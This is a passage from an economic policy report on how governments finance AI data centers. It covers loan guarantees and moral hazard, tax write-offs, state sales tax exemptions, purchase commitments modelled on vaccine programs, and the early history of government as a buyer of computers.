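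The program as a whole had lost about $1 billion of the little over $30 billion it had paid out, or roughly 3%, according to the department's figures from the early 2020s. Borrowers had paid several times the amount of those losses in interest, though much of it only covered what the Treasury pays to borrow. The 5% expected loss in the $10 billion example is a little higher than the program's 3%.

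But the average depends on what the department financed. Many of the loans went to solar farms and other power plants that already had contracts to sell their electricity to utilities for 20 years or more. The notable losses came from young manufacturers, such as Solyndra and the carmaker Fisker, that still had to win customers. A data center leased to Microsoft for 15 years resembles the solar farms, while one that depends on a young AI company is closer to the manufacturers, and its chips lose value much faster than solar panels.

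### Moral hazard and bailouts

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. Suppose the owners of the $10 billion project can choose between two designs. Ignoring interest, the safe design will be worth $11 billion. The risky one has an even chance of being worth $15 billion or $4 billion, so it is worth $9.5 billion on average, less than it costs to build.

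With $8.5 billion of guaranteed debt, the safe design leaves the owners $2.5 billion. The risky design leaves them $6.5 billion if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, an average of $3.25 billion. They will choose the risky design, and taxpayers can expect to lose $2.25 billion on it. Without a guarantee, private lenders would refuse to lend or demand a much higher rate. If the owners had to put in $3 billion and could borrow only $7 billion, both designs would leave them $4 billion on average, so they would no longer gain by choosing the risky one.

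The usual remedies are for government to require more equity, charge a fee that rises with risk, or guarantee only part of each loan so that the lender still has a reason to check the borrower. The reactor program applies the first by making Westinghouse and its partners commit their money upfront, although debt would still cover 78% of the cost of the parts. Lending for power instead of computers also reduces the danger, because other customers can use a transmission line in Texas if demand for AI falls, but few buyers would want aging chips.

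It was easy for Sacks to rule out a bailout in 2025, when no large AI company was in trouble. A future president might well decide differently after a crash, if a company with a trillion dollars of commitments were failing and losses were spreading through banks and pension funds. Lenders who expect a bailout will charge less today, even though no guarantee exists. Matt Calkins, who runs the software company Appian, told Quartz that a few very rich firms do most of the AI spending and can afford to lose it. His point is more reassuring about Google or Microsoft than about OpenAI and the developers that borrow against its leases.

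Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, argue that a bailout is already under way. They use law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and credit guarantees, and covert ones, such as looser regulation, tax relief and protection from competition. They class the 2026 permitting law as covert, which seems doubtful because the law makes data centers pay billions more for transmission. Their better example is a decision by securities regulators in the summer of 2026 to exempt some data center debt from important rules. The exemption costs the Treasury nothing, but it makes risky debt easier to spread through the financial system, which would add to the pressure for a bailout later.

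Travis Fisher of the libertarian Cato Institute objects to the power loans themselves. He told McDermott and Daly that the next administration would probably use the same authority to favor other kinds of energy. The $83 billion of canceled and rewritten loans supports his prediction. A developer planning a ten-year project can't count on credit that depends on who wins the next election.

### Ownership stakes as a share of the gains

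A lender at best gets its money back with interest, so the public gained little from Tesla's success but paid for Solyndra's failure. An ownership stake would give the public a share of the gains. In the $10 billion example, suppose success doubles the owners' equity to $3 billion. A public stake of about 16% would then be worth $470 million if the project succeeds. With a nine in ten chance of success, that would on average cover the expected loss of $425 million.

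In August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using money it had already awarded to the company. Trump said in September 2026 that the stake had made the government about "$60 billion" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Even if that figure is right, the gain is unrealized and comes from one successful investment. Because Intel was already due most of the money, the deal did more to give the government a share of Intel's gains than to finance new factories.

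The government could also take stakes in AI companies. In June 2026, Trump spoke of making the public a partner in the AI revolution, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) reported that Altman then suggested that leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds. In the September interview, Trump ruled out nationalizing the companies but said "I might" about taking stakes in them. Anthropic and the administration have denied discussing a stake.

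Donated shares would let the public benefit if AI companies became extremely valuable, including from any gains that came from help already given through permits, land and power. But the shares would not pay for any data centers, and they would give the government a financial reason to protect those companies when it writes the rules for AI and when one of them asks for a rescue.

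## Tax relief for data centers and servers

Tax relief reaches many more data centers than federal loan programs do. Any profitable company that buys servers can immediately deduct their full price from its federal taxable income, and about 40 states waive sales tax on servers. OpenAI has also asked for a much larger form of relief, a federal tax credit that now goes only to chip factories.

### The federal write-off

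Companies normally deduct the price of equipment from their taxable income over several years, a practice known as depreciation. The tax law that President Trump signed on July 4, 2025 lets them deduct the whole price in the first year. Servers, networking gear and cooling equipment qualify, according to Quartz.

Companies could already write off 100% of such purchases between late 2017 and the end of 2022, according to a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren from Congress's tax estimators, the Joint Committee on Taxation (2025). The share then fell by 20 percentage points a year, to 40% in 2025, and would have reached zero in 2027. The new law permanently restored the full write-off for equipment acquired and put to use after January 19, 2025.

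Without it, servers follow a five-year schedule. The first year counts as half a year, so the owner deducts 20% of the cost. After that, the owner deducts 40% of the remaining value each year, then switches to equal deductions near the end. The table applies this schedule to $1 billion of servers at a 21% tax rate. It uses an 8% discount rate, so a dollar received a year from now is worth about 93 cents today.

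| Year | Deduction ($ million) | Tax saved ($ million) | Value today ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200.0 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| 2 | 320.0 | 67.2 | 62.2 |
| 3 | 192.0 | 40.3 | 34.6 |
| 4 | 115.2 | 24.2 | 19.2 |
| 5 | 115.2 | 24.2 | 17.8 |
| 6 | 57.6 | 12.1 | 8.2 |
| Total | 1,000.0 | 210.0 | 184.0 |

With the immediate write-off, the company saves the whole $210 million in year 1. The total saving is the same, but getting it sooner is worth $26 million, or 2.6% of the price. The new law is worth only about $16 million more than the 40% write-off that applied in 2025.

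The gain is small because the ordinary schedule already lets the owner take 71% of the deductions within three years. For a billion dollars of 20-year property, such as barns, the same calculation gives a gain of about $95 million. The building that houses the servers doesn't qualify because companies deduct commercial buildings over 39 years.

In year 1 the company saves $210 million in tax instead of $42 million, which leaves it with an extra $168 million in cash, more than six times the lasting gain. It pays this back through higher taxes over the next five years. But if it buys another $1 billion of servers every year, new deferrals replace the old ones, and the total deferred tax climbs to about $378 million by the fifth year and stays there for as long as the company keeps buying. Wamhoff and Gardner (2026), in *How Four Big Pro-Trump Tech Companies Avoided Taxes*, liken this to an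 interest-free loan from the tax authorities.

For the hypothetical 1 GW campus, with $20 billion of computing hardware, the write-off would free about $3.4 billion in cash in the first year. The lasting gain would be $520 million, less than 2% of the campus's $30 billion cost.

### Who can use the cash

*Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior* (2017), the best-known study of earlier write-offs, suggests that companies respond more to immediate tax savings than to the lasting gain. Eric Zwick and James Mahon compared industries that buy mostly long-lived equipment, which gain more from a write-off, with industries that buy short-lived equipment. They estimated that the write-offs raised eligible investment by about 10% in 2001–2004 and 17% in 2008–2010. Small firms responded almost twice as strongly as large ones, and firms responded mainly when the policy cut their tax bill right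 away.

Early deductions are poorly suited to the companies building most AI data centers. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and the bank JPMorgan Chase together hold close to half a trillion dollars in cash, according to Groz (2026), so an earlier tax refund is unlikely to decide whether they build. A young AI company may need the cash badly but have no taxable profit to deduct from. It can carry the losses forward to later years, but it then loses much of the benefit of deducting early. If a profitable company such as Oracle owns the servers instead, it can take the deduction and perhaps charge the AI company a little less.

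The write-off favors building in the United States, because equipment used mainly abroad doesn't qualify. That may influence a company choosing between Texas and Abu Dhabi, though a 2.6% difference matters less than how quickly a site can get power.

### The cost to the Treasury and the savings companies report

The Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that the permanent write-off would reduce federal revenue by $362.7 billion across all industries between 2025 and 2034. Technology companies, including telecommunications firms and chipmakers, claimed 13% of these deductions in 2022. At that share, they would account for about $48 billion of the cost, but the real figure is probably much higher because their spending on equipment has grown so fast since then.

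Some of the tax relief could not have changed companies' plans because it covered purchases they had already made. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) put the 2025 cost of these write-offs at $16 billion. An owner who installed servers in March 2025, for example, received a tax cut in July for a decision made under the old rules.

Most of the tax savings reported in the press for the largest companies come from provisions other than accelerated depreciation. ITEP's *Six Companies Reaped Record-Setting $83 Billion in Federal Tax Breaks Last Year* (2026) gives 2025 totals of $18.7 billion for Microsoft, $18.4 billion for Alphabet, $17.4 billion for Amazon, $13.7 billion for Meta and $6.8 billion for Nvidia. ITEP, a think tank critical of corporate tax breaks, includes research deductions, stock options and export income in these figures. An ITEP analyst told Groz that accelerated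 depreciation saved Microsoft close to $12 billion and Amazon $6.5 billion. Wamhoff and Gardner put the savings from accelerated depreciation at $15.3 billion for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Tesla combined, about 30% of those four companies' total savings.

Amazon's federal cash tax fell from $7.6 billion in 2024 to $2.8 billion in 2025, even though its US profit before tax rose from $62 billion to $90 billion, according to the *Income Taxes* note in its annual report. Over the same year, the tax it had deferred through depreciation grew by $6.9 billion. Amazon argues that faster deductions change only the timing of its payments. That is true of each server, but while Amazon keeps expanding, deductions on new servers keep postponing the date on which it pays the balance.

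### State exemptions

State sales tax relief is worth more per server than the federal write-off. Texas charges 6.25%, so an exemption saves the buyer $62.5 million on $1 billion of equipment. The buyer could have deducted the sales tax from its taxable income, so the net saving is about $49 million, nearly twice the lasting gain from the federal write-off. Chips also need replacing every few years, and an exemption that lasts 20 years covers each new set.

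Virginia's tax exemption saved data centers $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year, and about 90% of the industry used it, according to a 2024 state study reported by the Fredericksburg Free Press. Five companies received 82% of the benefit that year, according to The Commonwealth Institute, a Virginia research group. Axios' *Watchdog* (2025) reported savings of at least $2.7 billion from 2015 to 2024, but that total is probably too low because the state changed how it keeps records.

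The cost of tax relief has grown fastest in Texas. The Texas Senate Committee on Finance's *Minutes* (2026) put it at $14.6 million for the 2014–15 budget period and a projected $3.3 billion for 2028–29. The annual cost passed $1 billion in 2025, according to ABC13's *Texas gave data centers more than $1 billion in tax breaks* (2026). State officials expect to raise the projections because they approved 59 more data centers in the first seven months of 2026 and expect to approve about ten a month after that.

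Texas requires little in return. The owner of a large data center must invest $500 million, reserve 20 MW of transmission capacity and create 40 well-paid jobs. The hypothetical campus would save $1.25 billion on its first set of computers, or $31 million for each required job. Owners can use the exemption immediately and have five years to meet the conditions. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the state had audited 20 of the 138 approved data centers by July 2026 and found six in breach, at least four of them for creating too few jobs. The owners of those six must repay the tax.

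Property tax is mostly local. A county that taxed the campus's $20 billion of hardware at 1% would collect $200 million in the first year, and less as the machines lost value. Revenue on this scale can greatly expand a local budget. Loudoun County, Virginia, collected more than $154 million from computer equipment in the 2018 fiscal year, before the AI boom. According to JLARC, the state legislature's auditor, some Virginia localities have nonetheless sharply cut their tax rates on such equipment to attract data centers.

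The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, disputes that sales tax exemptions are subsidies. It argues that states normally, and rightly, exempt business equipment. The usual reason is that a tax on equipment raises the price of what the business sells, which the state may then tax again. That is a reasonable case for the exemption as tax policy, but it isn't evidence of whether the exemption causes anyone to build data centers.

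### How much Virginia's exemption changed

JLARC's *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019) is the most detailed attempt to answer that question. University of Virginia economists working for JLARC estimated that, over 20 years, the exemption was worth 21% of the operating costs of the data centers using it. They then applied a scale developed by the economist Timothy Bartik, which converts the size of an incentive into the share of activity it causes, and estimated that the exemption accounted for "up to 90 percent" of these data centers' economic activity.

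Data centers using the exemption accounted for about 72% of the data center investment announced in Virginia. Taken at face value, this means that as much as 65% of the state's announced total might have gone elsewhere without the exemption.

The number is less reliable than its frequent use suggests. Virginia's sales tax is about 6%, so the exemption can't exceed about 6% of any total that includes the equipment. The 21% figure must therefore exclude most of what a data center costs. With hardware included, the same scale would presumably give a much lower number. Bartik's own 2018 review of earlier studies found that typical incentives change between 2% and 25% of the decisions they target.

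JLARC acknowledged that its method considers only costs. It leaves out the fiber-optic lines, skilled workers and government customers that had made northern Virginia a center of the industry before the first exemption in 2008. JLARC also interviewed data center companies, all of which said the exemption decided their choice between sites with similar costs. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible and much narrower than the 90% estimate.

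Drawing on JLARC's later reports from 2024 and 2025, Cardinal News (2026) ranked the exemption as Virginia's second-best incentive, with $6.10 of labor income for every $1 of tax given up. Any such ratio depends on how much of the income the exemption caused. The 2019 study's estimate of 7,665 jobs a year, for example, assumes that 90% of the activity was due to the exemption. If the true share were 30%, the estimate would fall to about 2,550.

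### Moving a data center or adding one

Even if Virginia's exemption caused 90% of the state's data center investment, most of those data centers would have opened in another state without it, so attracting them to Virginia added almost nothing to the country's computing capacity. The auditor counted them because its job was to measure what Virginia gained.

In *Evaluating State and Local Business Incentives* (2020), Cailin Slattery and Owen Zidar compared counties that won a large subsidized employer with the runners-up for the same project. Jobs in the employer's own industry rose in the winning counties, but they found no strong evidence of broader local growth. Most of their cases were factories and offices with far more permanent workers than a data center has, so a data center's wider benefits could well be even smaller.

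Competition between states also reduces the advantage of offering an exemption. In 2019 JLARC counted 28 states with a sales tax exemption for data centers and five with no sales tax. The number with exemptions has since risen to between 38 and 40, according to Robinson's *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*. When nearly every rival offers the same terms, a state pays the full cost of its exemption just to keep up.

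If every state ended its exemption at once, a 6% tax on $20 billion of hardware would raise the cost of the 1 GW campus by 4%. If companies cut construction in proportion, the country would lose one campus in 25. It would lose none if construction were limited by the supply of power, because companies would still fill every site they could connect. An exemption can even reduce capacity by changing where companies build. If it draws a campus to Virginia, the campus will be on PJM's grid, where power may be harder to get than in a state without the tax break.

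### States that have cut back

Several states changed their exemptions in 2026. Pennsylvania's legislature passed a repeal in late June, as Corbley (2026) reported in *Tax Breaks for Data Centers Are Ending, With More States Revoking Them*. Arizona's budget freezes its exemption through 2029, according to *Data centers dominated 2026 session* (Priest, 2026). Ohio's governor imposed a moratorium. Washington State has ended its exemption for replacement servers, a change the governor's office expects to raise $60 million a year. Governor Bob Ferguson wants to end the rest.

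Virginia came close to ending its tax exemption for data centers. Its Senate proposed ending the exemption in 2027, and the dispute left the state without a budget when the regular session closed. Taylor (2026) reported in *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive* that lawmakers kept the exemption in June but added the first statewide tax on data centers' electricity use. In Texas, Senate finance committee chair Joan Huffman plans a bill in the next session to reform or repeal the state's exemption.

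Collins (2026) warned in *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions* that repeals could raise costs by more than 7%. That looks high for a whole campus, unless combined state and local tax rates exceed 7% and apply to nearly everything on the site. The repeals should at least produce better evidence than JLARC had about whether exemptions influence where developers build. If developers keep building in Pennsylvania at the same rate as in neighboring states, its exemption mostly subsidized data centers they would have built anyway.

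### The chip-factory credit

A tax credit is much more generous than a deduction because it reduces the tax bill itself. Congress created a 25% credit for semiconductor factories in 2022, and the rate is now 35%. The statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 26, Internal Revenue Code*, excludes factories whose construction begins after December 31, 2026. Leaders of the Senate Finance Committee have called for an extension, according to Leddy.

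Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) reported that OpenAI's proposed extension would cover data centers, server makers and grid equipment such as transformers. On $1 billion of servers, a 35% credit would be worth $350 million. Companies normally can't also deduct the part of a purchase that a credit covers, so they would lose deductions worth $73.5 million. The net gain of about $277 million would still be more than ten times the gain from the write-off.

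For the hypothetical campus, the credit on computers alone would cost the Treasury $7 billion. A chip company can claim the existing credit as a cash payment even if it owes no tax. If the credit on computers worked the same way, it would reach young AI companies that get little from the write-off, and it could change what they can build. Google and Microsoft would also collect it for campuses they already plan to build. Because chips are scarce, some of the money would probably go to chipmakers through higher prices.

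## Government commitments to buy computing or power

Besides lowering a data center's costs through tax relief, a government can provide demand by promising to buy its computing, or to buy power or materials from its suppliers. Since the start of 2025, federal agencies have made such promises for electricity and minerals, but apparently not yet for large amounts of AI computing.

### How a purchase contract brings in lenders

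An offtake agreement lets a developer borrow against income that a buyer has already promised. Suppose a site and its buildings cost $10 billion and, after running costs, would earn $1.4 billion a year in a good market and $600 million in a weak one. Lenders plan for the weak market and want income of at least 1.3 times the debt payments, so they accept payments of no more than $460 million a year. That is enough to repay about $4.2 billion over 15 years at 7% interest.

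If a reliable buyer instead commits to pay $1.2 billion a year for those 15 years, the same rule allows loan payments of $920 million a year and a loan of $8.4 billion. The developer gives up the chance of earning $1.4 billion but can borrow twice as much.

Purchase commitments take four main forms. In the table, price risk is the chance that the market price falls, volume risk is the chance that too few customers want the product, and technology risk is the chance that it fails or becomes outdated.

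| Form | What the buyer promises | Price risk | Volume risk | Technology risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm purchase | To buy a set quantity at a set price | Buyer | Buyer, up to the set quantity | Seller until delivery, then buyer |
| Capacity payment | To pay for access to a plant or machines, used or not | Buyer | Buyer | Seller if they fail, buyer if they become outdated |
| Price floor | To pay the difference if the market price falls below a set level | Buyer below the floor, seller above it | Seller, unless the floor covers unsold stock | Seller |
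| Advance market commitment | To subsidize each unit sold of a product that meets a standard | Shared, since the subsidy is fixed | Mostly seller | Seller |

Private AI contracts often use capacity payments, also known as take-or-pay. In April 2026 the small firm Axe Compute announced a three-year, $260 million contract of this kind for 2,304 Nvidia chips, according to Parameter. That comes to about $4.30 per chip-hour, including storage. But Axe's revenue over the previous year was only $130,000, so a lender would have to worry about whether it could deliver.

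### Advance market commitments and vaccines

*Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) explains these commitments as a solution to the hold-up problem. A company has to pay for research and a factory before it negotiates a price. Buyers can then push the price down, because the company would rather sell cheaply than leave the factory idle. A company that expects this will build too little, or nothing.

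Suppose a company can build a factory for $500 million and then make 200 million doses of a vaccine for $1 each. Buyers value each dose at $5, so the doses are worth $800 million more than they cost to make. If the two sides negotiate after construction and split that sum evenly, the company gets $400 million and loses $100 million, so it won't build. If the buyers commit beforehand to pay $4 a dose, the company earns $600 million after production costs, enough to cover the factory, and the buyers still gain $200 million.

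A fixed subsidy per dose doesn't fully solve the problem. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) point out in *Advance Market Commitments* that a sole supplier could build a small factory and collect the whole fund slowly. They recommend tying the money to the capacity each company commits to provide.

In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to a pilot program for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium then killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. A company that promised to supply a share of the 200 million doses needed each year would get the same share of the fund as a subsidy on its first sales. In return it had to cap its price at $3.50 a dose for ten years. In 2010 GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, which entitled each to 15% of the fund, or $225 million. Suitable vaccines were already in late trials, so the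 money mainly encouraged companies to expand production.

By 2016 countries were receiving more than 160 million doses of pneumococcal vaccine a year. Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccines saved 700,000 lives, but acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without the commitment. Their best evidence is a comparison with rotavirus vaccine, which the same international agency bought over a similar period without such a commitment. Pneumococcal vaccine coverage in poor countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster than rotavirus coverage did. This is encouraging, but it compares only two vaccines, and the three economists had helped design the pilot. An outside review, The Unjournal's *Unjournal Evals*, called for further checks on the estimates.

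### Operation Warp Speed

When delay is very harmful, a buyer should be willing to overpay. Kremer and colleagues calculate that offering $3.50 a dose was better than offering $2 if there was even a 4% risk that companies would refuse the lower price. The case for overpaying was much stronger during the Covid-19 pandemic, when governments used variations on these commitments to buy vaccines.

Operation Warp Speed, the US program launched in May 2020, ordered vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. In July 2020 the government agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, days before the company began its main trial. The government would pay for doses only if regulators authorized the vaccine, so Pfizer bore the risk that the vaccine would not work.

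With other companies, the government took on much more of that risk. It gave Moderna about $1 billion for development and then ordered 100 million doses for $1.5 billion. It also committed up to $1.2 billion to AstraZeneca, whose vaccine US regulators never authorized. Paying early let companies set up production while trials were still running. The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines were ready for use in December 2020, 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. Pfizer would probably have moved quickly anyway, since many rich countries were eager to buy. Moderna had never brought a product to market and needed the money more.

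### Whether AI computing fits the theory

These cases suggest that a purchase promise speeds up supply most when sellers are unsure of future demand, have to spend heavily before they can sell, and face a buyer who could force the price down afterwards.

AI computing clearly meets only the second condition. A developer spends billions before a campus opens, and can't move the building or its power lines if the tenant leaves. But demand is strong for now, and private customers already sign large contracts. Google agreed in June 2026 to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for computing, according to Morales's *Google signs $920M monthly compute deal with SpaceX* (2026). That deal runs until mid-2029, and Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month in a separate deal, according to InternetUA's *Пентагон планує купити у SpaceX потужності для ШІ на кілька мільярдів доларів* (2026). The risk of later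 bargaining is also limited, because developers can choose among many tenants and usually agree on the rent before they build.

A large federal order today would therefore mostly put the government ahead of another customer. It could help a developer with no tenant, such as Fermi America in Texas, but a site that can't attract a tenant in a market this strong probably has other problems. A federal purchase commitment would help more with classified data centers, where the government is almost the only possible customer. It would also help more if private demand collapsed, although buying computing to keep developers solvent would amount to a bailout.

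### What federal agencies buy now

Executive Order 14318 lists offtake agreements among the support the Commerce Department may arrange for data centers. As of early December 2026, no federal agency appears to have announced one for AI computing.

The Pentagon came closest to a commitment to buy computing. *SpaceX in Negotiations With DOW Over AI Computing Capacity* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in July 2026 it was negotiating to buy data center capacity from SpaceX in a deal that could be worth billions of dollars, though people familiar with the talks said they could still fail. Battelle's *On-Premises Next-Gen AI Compute Data Center* (2026), a request for information about building an AI data center at a national laboratory, states that Battelle has not committed to signing a contract. In Utah, the Army has chosen companies to finance and build data centers at Dugway Proving Ground at no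 upfront cost to taxpayers, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers*.

Agencies do buy many ordinary AI and software services. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and several developers offered their chatbots to civilian agencies for $1 or less. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to run AI on its classified networks (GovWin IQ, *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors*). Its ten-year, $7 billion deal with Oracle is larger, but mostly combines existing software licenses and should save $441 million (Collins, 2026, *Oracle awarded 10-year $7 billion Pentagon deal*).

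Private contracts are far bigger:

| Buyer and seller | What the buyer gets | Approximate amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Oracle | Computing from up to 4.5 GW of data centers | Over $60 billion |
| Anthropic and SpaceX | Computing | $15 billion |
| Google and SpaceX | Computing | $11 billion |
| Pentagon and Oracle | Software and services | $0.7 billion |

Some suppliers are preparing for federal customers anyway. Amazon's cloud business and Nvidia plan federal "AI factories" with 100,000 chips (Edwards, 2026, *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories*). At Abilene's ratio of power to chips, those would need about 200 MW of IT power. Companies contribute to the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, an AI program for scientific research, in the hope of earning revenue later (Host, 2026, *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions*).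 This is almost the reverse of offtake, because the companies take the risk that no order follows.

A federal promise may also be worth less to a lender than it seems. Perkins Coie notes that federal procurement rules apply when the government is a data center's customer. Those rules generally let an agency cancel a contract for its own convenience, and Congress usually funds agencies one year at a time. To borrow on good terms, a developer would need a contract that provides for a large cancellation payment. Political disputes are another risk. In September 2026 the Pentagon was about to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

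### Proposals for a public reserve

When Sam Altman rejected guarantees for OpenAI's data centers in a November 2025 post, he also suggested that governments could buy a lot of computing power and decide how to use it. He favored a national reserve of computing power that would serve the government rather than private companies. In 2023, a federal task force made a more modest proposal to spend $2.6 billion over six years on computing for researchers, and the National Science Foundation started a pilot the next year.

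The Pentagon's latest request is much larger. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests $46 billion for AI infrastructure. The infrastructure would be mostly government-owned, but some money would go to sites that contractors own and run. At Epoch AI's figure for typical costs, $46 billion would pay for about 1.5 GW of facility power, though secure military sites would cost more. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a $29.5 billion plan, apparently part of the same request, for hardened data centers and their first chips.

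Congress may not provide the $46 billion. It is part of a $350 billion request that depends on reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. Senior Republicans doubted the plan by the summer, according to *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026). In November, Democratic Senator Chris Coons said Congress was "out of time" for it (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*). The Senate's defense bill would move only about $69 billion of the $350 billion into regular funding (Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, *Defense, 2027*).

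A reserve of computing is also harder to preserve than an oil reserve, which keeps for decades. Unused computing time is lost, and idle chips lose value. If the government bought the $20 billion of hardware for a 1 GW campus and left it idle, and the computing that a dollar buys grew 30% a year, roughly its long-run pace, the same computing would cost $15.4 billion new after one year, a loss of $4.6 billion. After three years it would cost about $9 billion.

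The government could avoid most of this waste by letting companies use the machines until an emergency. It already has a similar arrangement with airlines, which promise planes for military emergencies and get peacetime government business in return. The Defense Production Act also lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers' when national defense requires it, which weakens the case for keeping spare chips. Buying chips for a reserve during a shortage would also raise prices for everyone else.

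### Promises to suppliers

The Pentagon's best-known recent price floor covers rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets. In July 2025 it agreed to guarantee MP Materials, which owns a mine in California, at least $110 per kilogram of neodymium-praseodymium for ten years. That was more than $40 above the Chinese benchmark price, according to Argus Media's *US DoD to invest $400mn in rare earth producer MP* (2025). The floor applies whether the company sells the material or stockpiles it, so the Pentagon bears some of the risk that material goes unsold as well as the risk that prices fall.

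The Pentagon pays MP Materials the difference when the market price of its rare earths is below $110 per kilogram and takes 30% of any gain above that price, according to Barchart's *DoD Backs MP Materials (MP) in $110/kg Rare Earth Pricing Deal*. For every 1,000 metric tons, the Pentagon would owe $40 million at a market price of $70 per kilogram and receive $6 million at $130.

MP Materials will also build a magnet factory, due to open in 2028, with a capacity of 10,000 metric tons a year. The Pentagon committed to a ten-year offtake agreement for all of its output, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *MP Materials Deal Marks a Significant Shift in US Rare Earths Policy*. The company's announcement, in Magnetics Magazine's *MP Materials Announces Transformational Public-Private Partnership with the Department of Defense*, instead says the Pentagon will ensure that military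 and commercial customers buy all the magnets. Two banks committed $1 billion of financing alongside the deal. The purchase commitment and price floor probably helped persuade them, but the Pentagon also invested $400 million in the company and offered loans, so the financing can't be attributed to the price floor alone.

Rare earths fit the theory much better than AI computing does. A mine and a magnet factory are expensive, and Chinese producers could undercut them after they open. Missiles fit even better, because the government is the main buyer and can easily cut its orders after a war. The Senate's defense bill includes $40.6 billion for new multiyear missile contracts, which shows that Congress will fund long commitments when it wants factories to expand.

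In January 2025 the government agreed to buy $840 million of electricity from Constellation over ten years, partly to support upgrades at its nuclear plants. A year later the Energy Department awarded $2.7 billion to expand uranium enrichment, according to its *Powering America's AI Future*. Enrichment companies hesitate to build plants before reactor owners order fuel, while developers of some new reactors can't easily sell them without a fuel supply. Public money can break that deadlock, but any extra power for data centers will come mostly in the 2030s.

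A purchase promise could work better for gas turbines, since their makers have been reluctant to expand. The $3 billion turbine plant in the earlier example needed orders from three campuses to break even. If the government promised to make up any shortfall below three orders, the maker could safely build and all four developers could safely order. The government would pay nothing if at least three ordered, but it could owe up to $3 billion if the developers' plans fell through.

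## Government as first large customer for computers, chips and rockets

Federal orders mattered far more when computers, chips and private rockets were new than they do for AI computing today. In each of those earlier cases, an agency wanted something that few others would yet buy, and paid for it before the technology was proven. The effect of this money depended largely on whether the supplier had other customers.

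### SAGE and IBM in the 1950s

In the early 1950s the US Air Force wanted to track Soviet bombers by combining the signals of many radars into one picture. Work on the system, called SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), began in 1952, and it went into operation in 1958. It linked dozens of radar stations, airports, weather bureaus and command centers, according to the Computer History Museum's *SAGE*. It cost over $10 billion, or more than $70 billion in 2000 dollars, according to the museum's *How Big Was SAGE?* MIT's Lincoln Laboratory managed the project, and IBM developed and manufactured the computers.

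SAGE brought in 80% of IBM's computing revenue between 1952 and 1955, according to IBM. Noble recounts that Air Force contracts, mostly for SAGE, supplied over half of that revenue across the decade. He also reports that 7,000 to 8,000 IBM employees worked on the system at its peak. Estimates of IBM's total earnings from SAGE range from about $500 million, in *History of Computing #1* from Dr. Dobb's, to over $1 billion, from the museum. Both may be right, because the museum counts the system's whole life, which lasted into the 1980s.

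These sums dominated IBM's young computer business but not the company as a whole. IBM's revenue reached $1 billion in 1957, largely from punched-card machines that it rented to offices. IBM could have paid for a computer business without the Air Force, though probably a smaller one at first.

IBM also learned from SAGE, and later used that experience in SABRE, the airline reservation system it built with American Airlines. A SAGE computer had to respond to radar signals as they arrived, while most computers of the day processed data in batches. It had more than 50,000 vacuum tubes, which burned out often, but it ran more than 99.97% of the time because a second processor was on standby.

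The most valuable component was magnetic core memory, which stores each bit of data in a tiny magnetized ring. MIT researchers developed it with military money, and IBM put it into a commercial computer, the 704, in late 1955, well before SAGE was operational. The price of core memory later fell from about a dollar a bit to about a cent as manufacturers built it into thousands of commercial computers. The SAGE computers have no comparable price history because IBM built only a few dozen and never sold the design to private customers.

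Private demand for computers soon exceeded early expectations. In 1950, the prevailing opinion was that eight or ten giant computers would meet everyone's needs, according to History of Computer Communications' *The Entrance of IBM*. By 1951, the British tea-shop company J. Lyons was running office work on its own computer. IBM's 650, a much smaller machine than SAGE's, went on sale in 1954 and had nearly 2,000 buyers by 1962, according to the online history *Era 1 and Era 2 Breakthroughs and Failures*. The 650 stored its data on a rotating drum, so it did not depend on core memory.

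Commercial computers would therefore have arrived at about the same time without SAGE. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) describes how IBM built its electronic computer capability internally, while its rival Remington Rand bought two computer firms. Core memory might have reached the market only a year or two later, since engineers outside MIT were working on similar designs. Large systems that respond instantly, such as SABRE, could have taken several years longer. Dr. Dobb's goes further, suggesting that without SAGE, IBM might have lacked the money or skill for System/360, the family of computers that dominated the market from the mid-1960s. A lack of money seems doubtful, given what IBM earned elsewhere, but a lack of skill is more plausible.

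SAGE probably affected which company led the computer industry more than whether the industry existed. IBM had thousands of engineers working on advanced computers at public expense, and its competitors had far fewer.

### Circuits for missiles and the Moon

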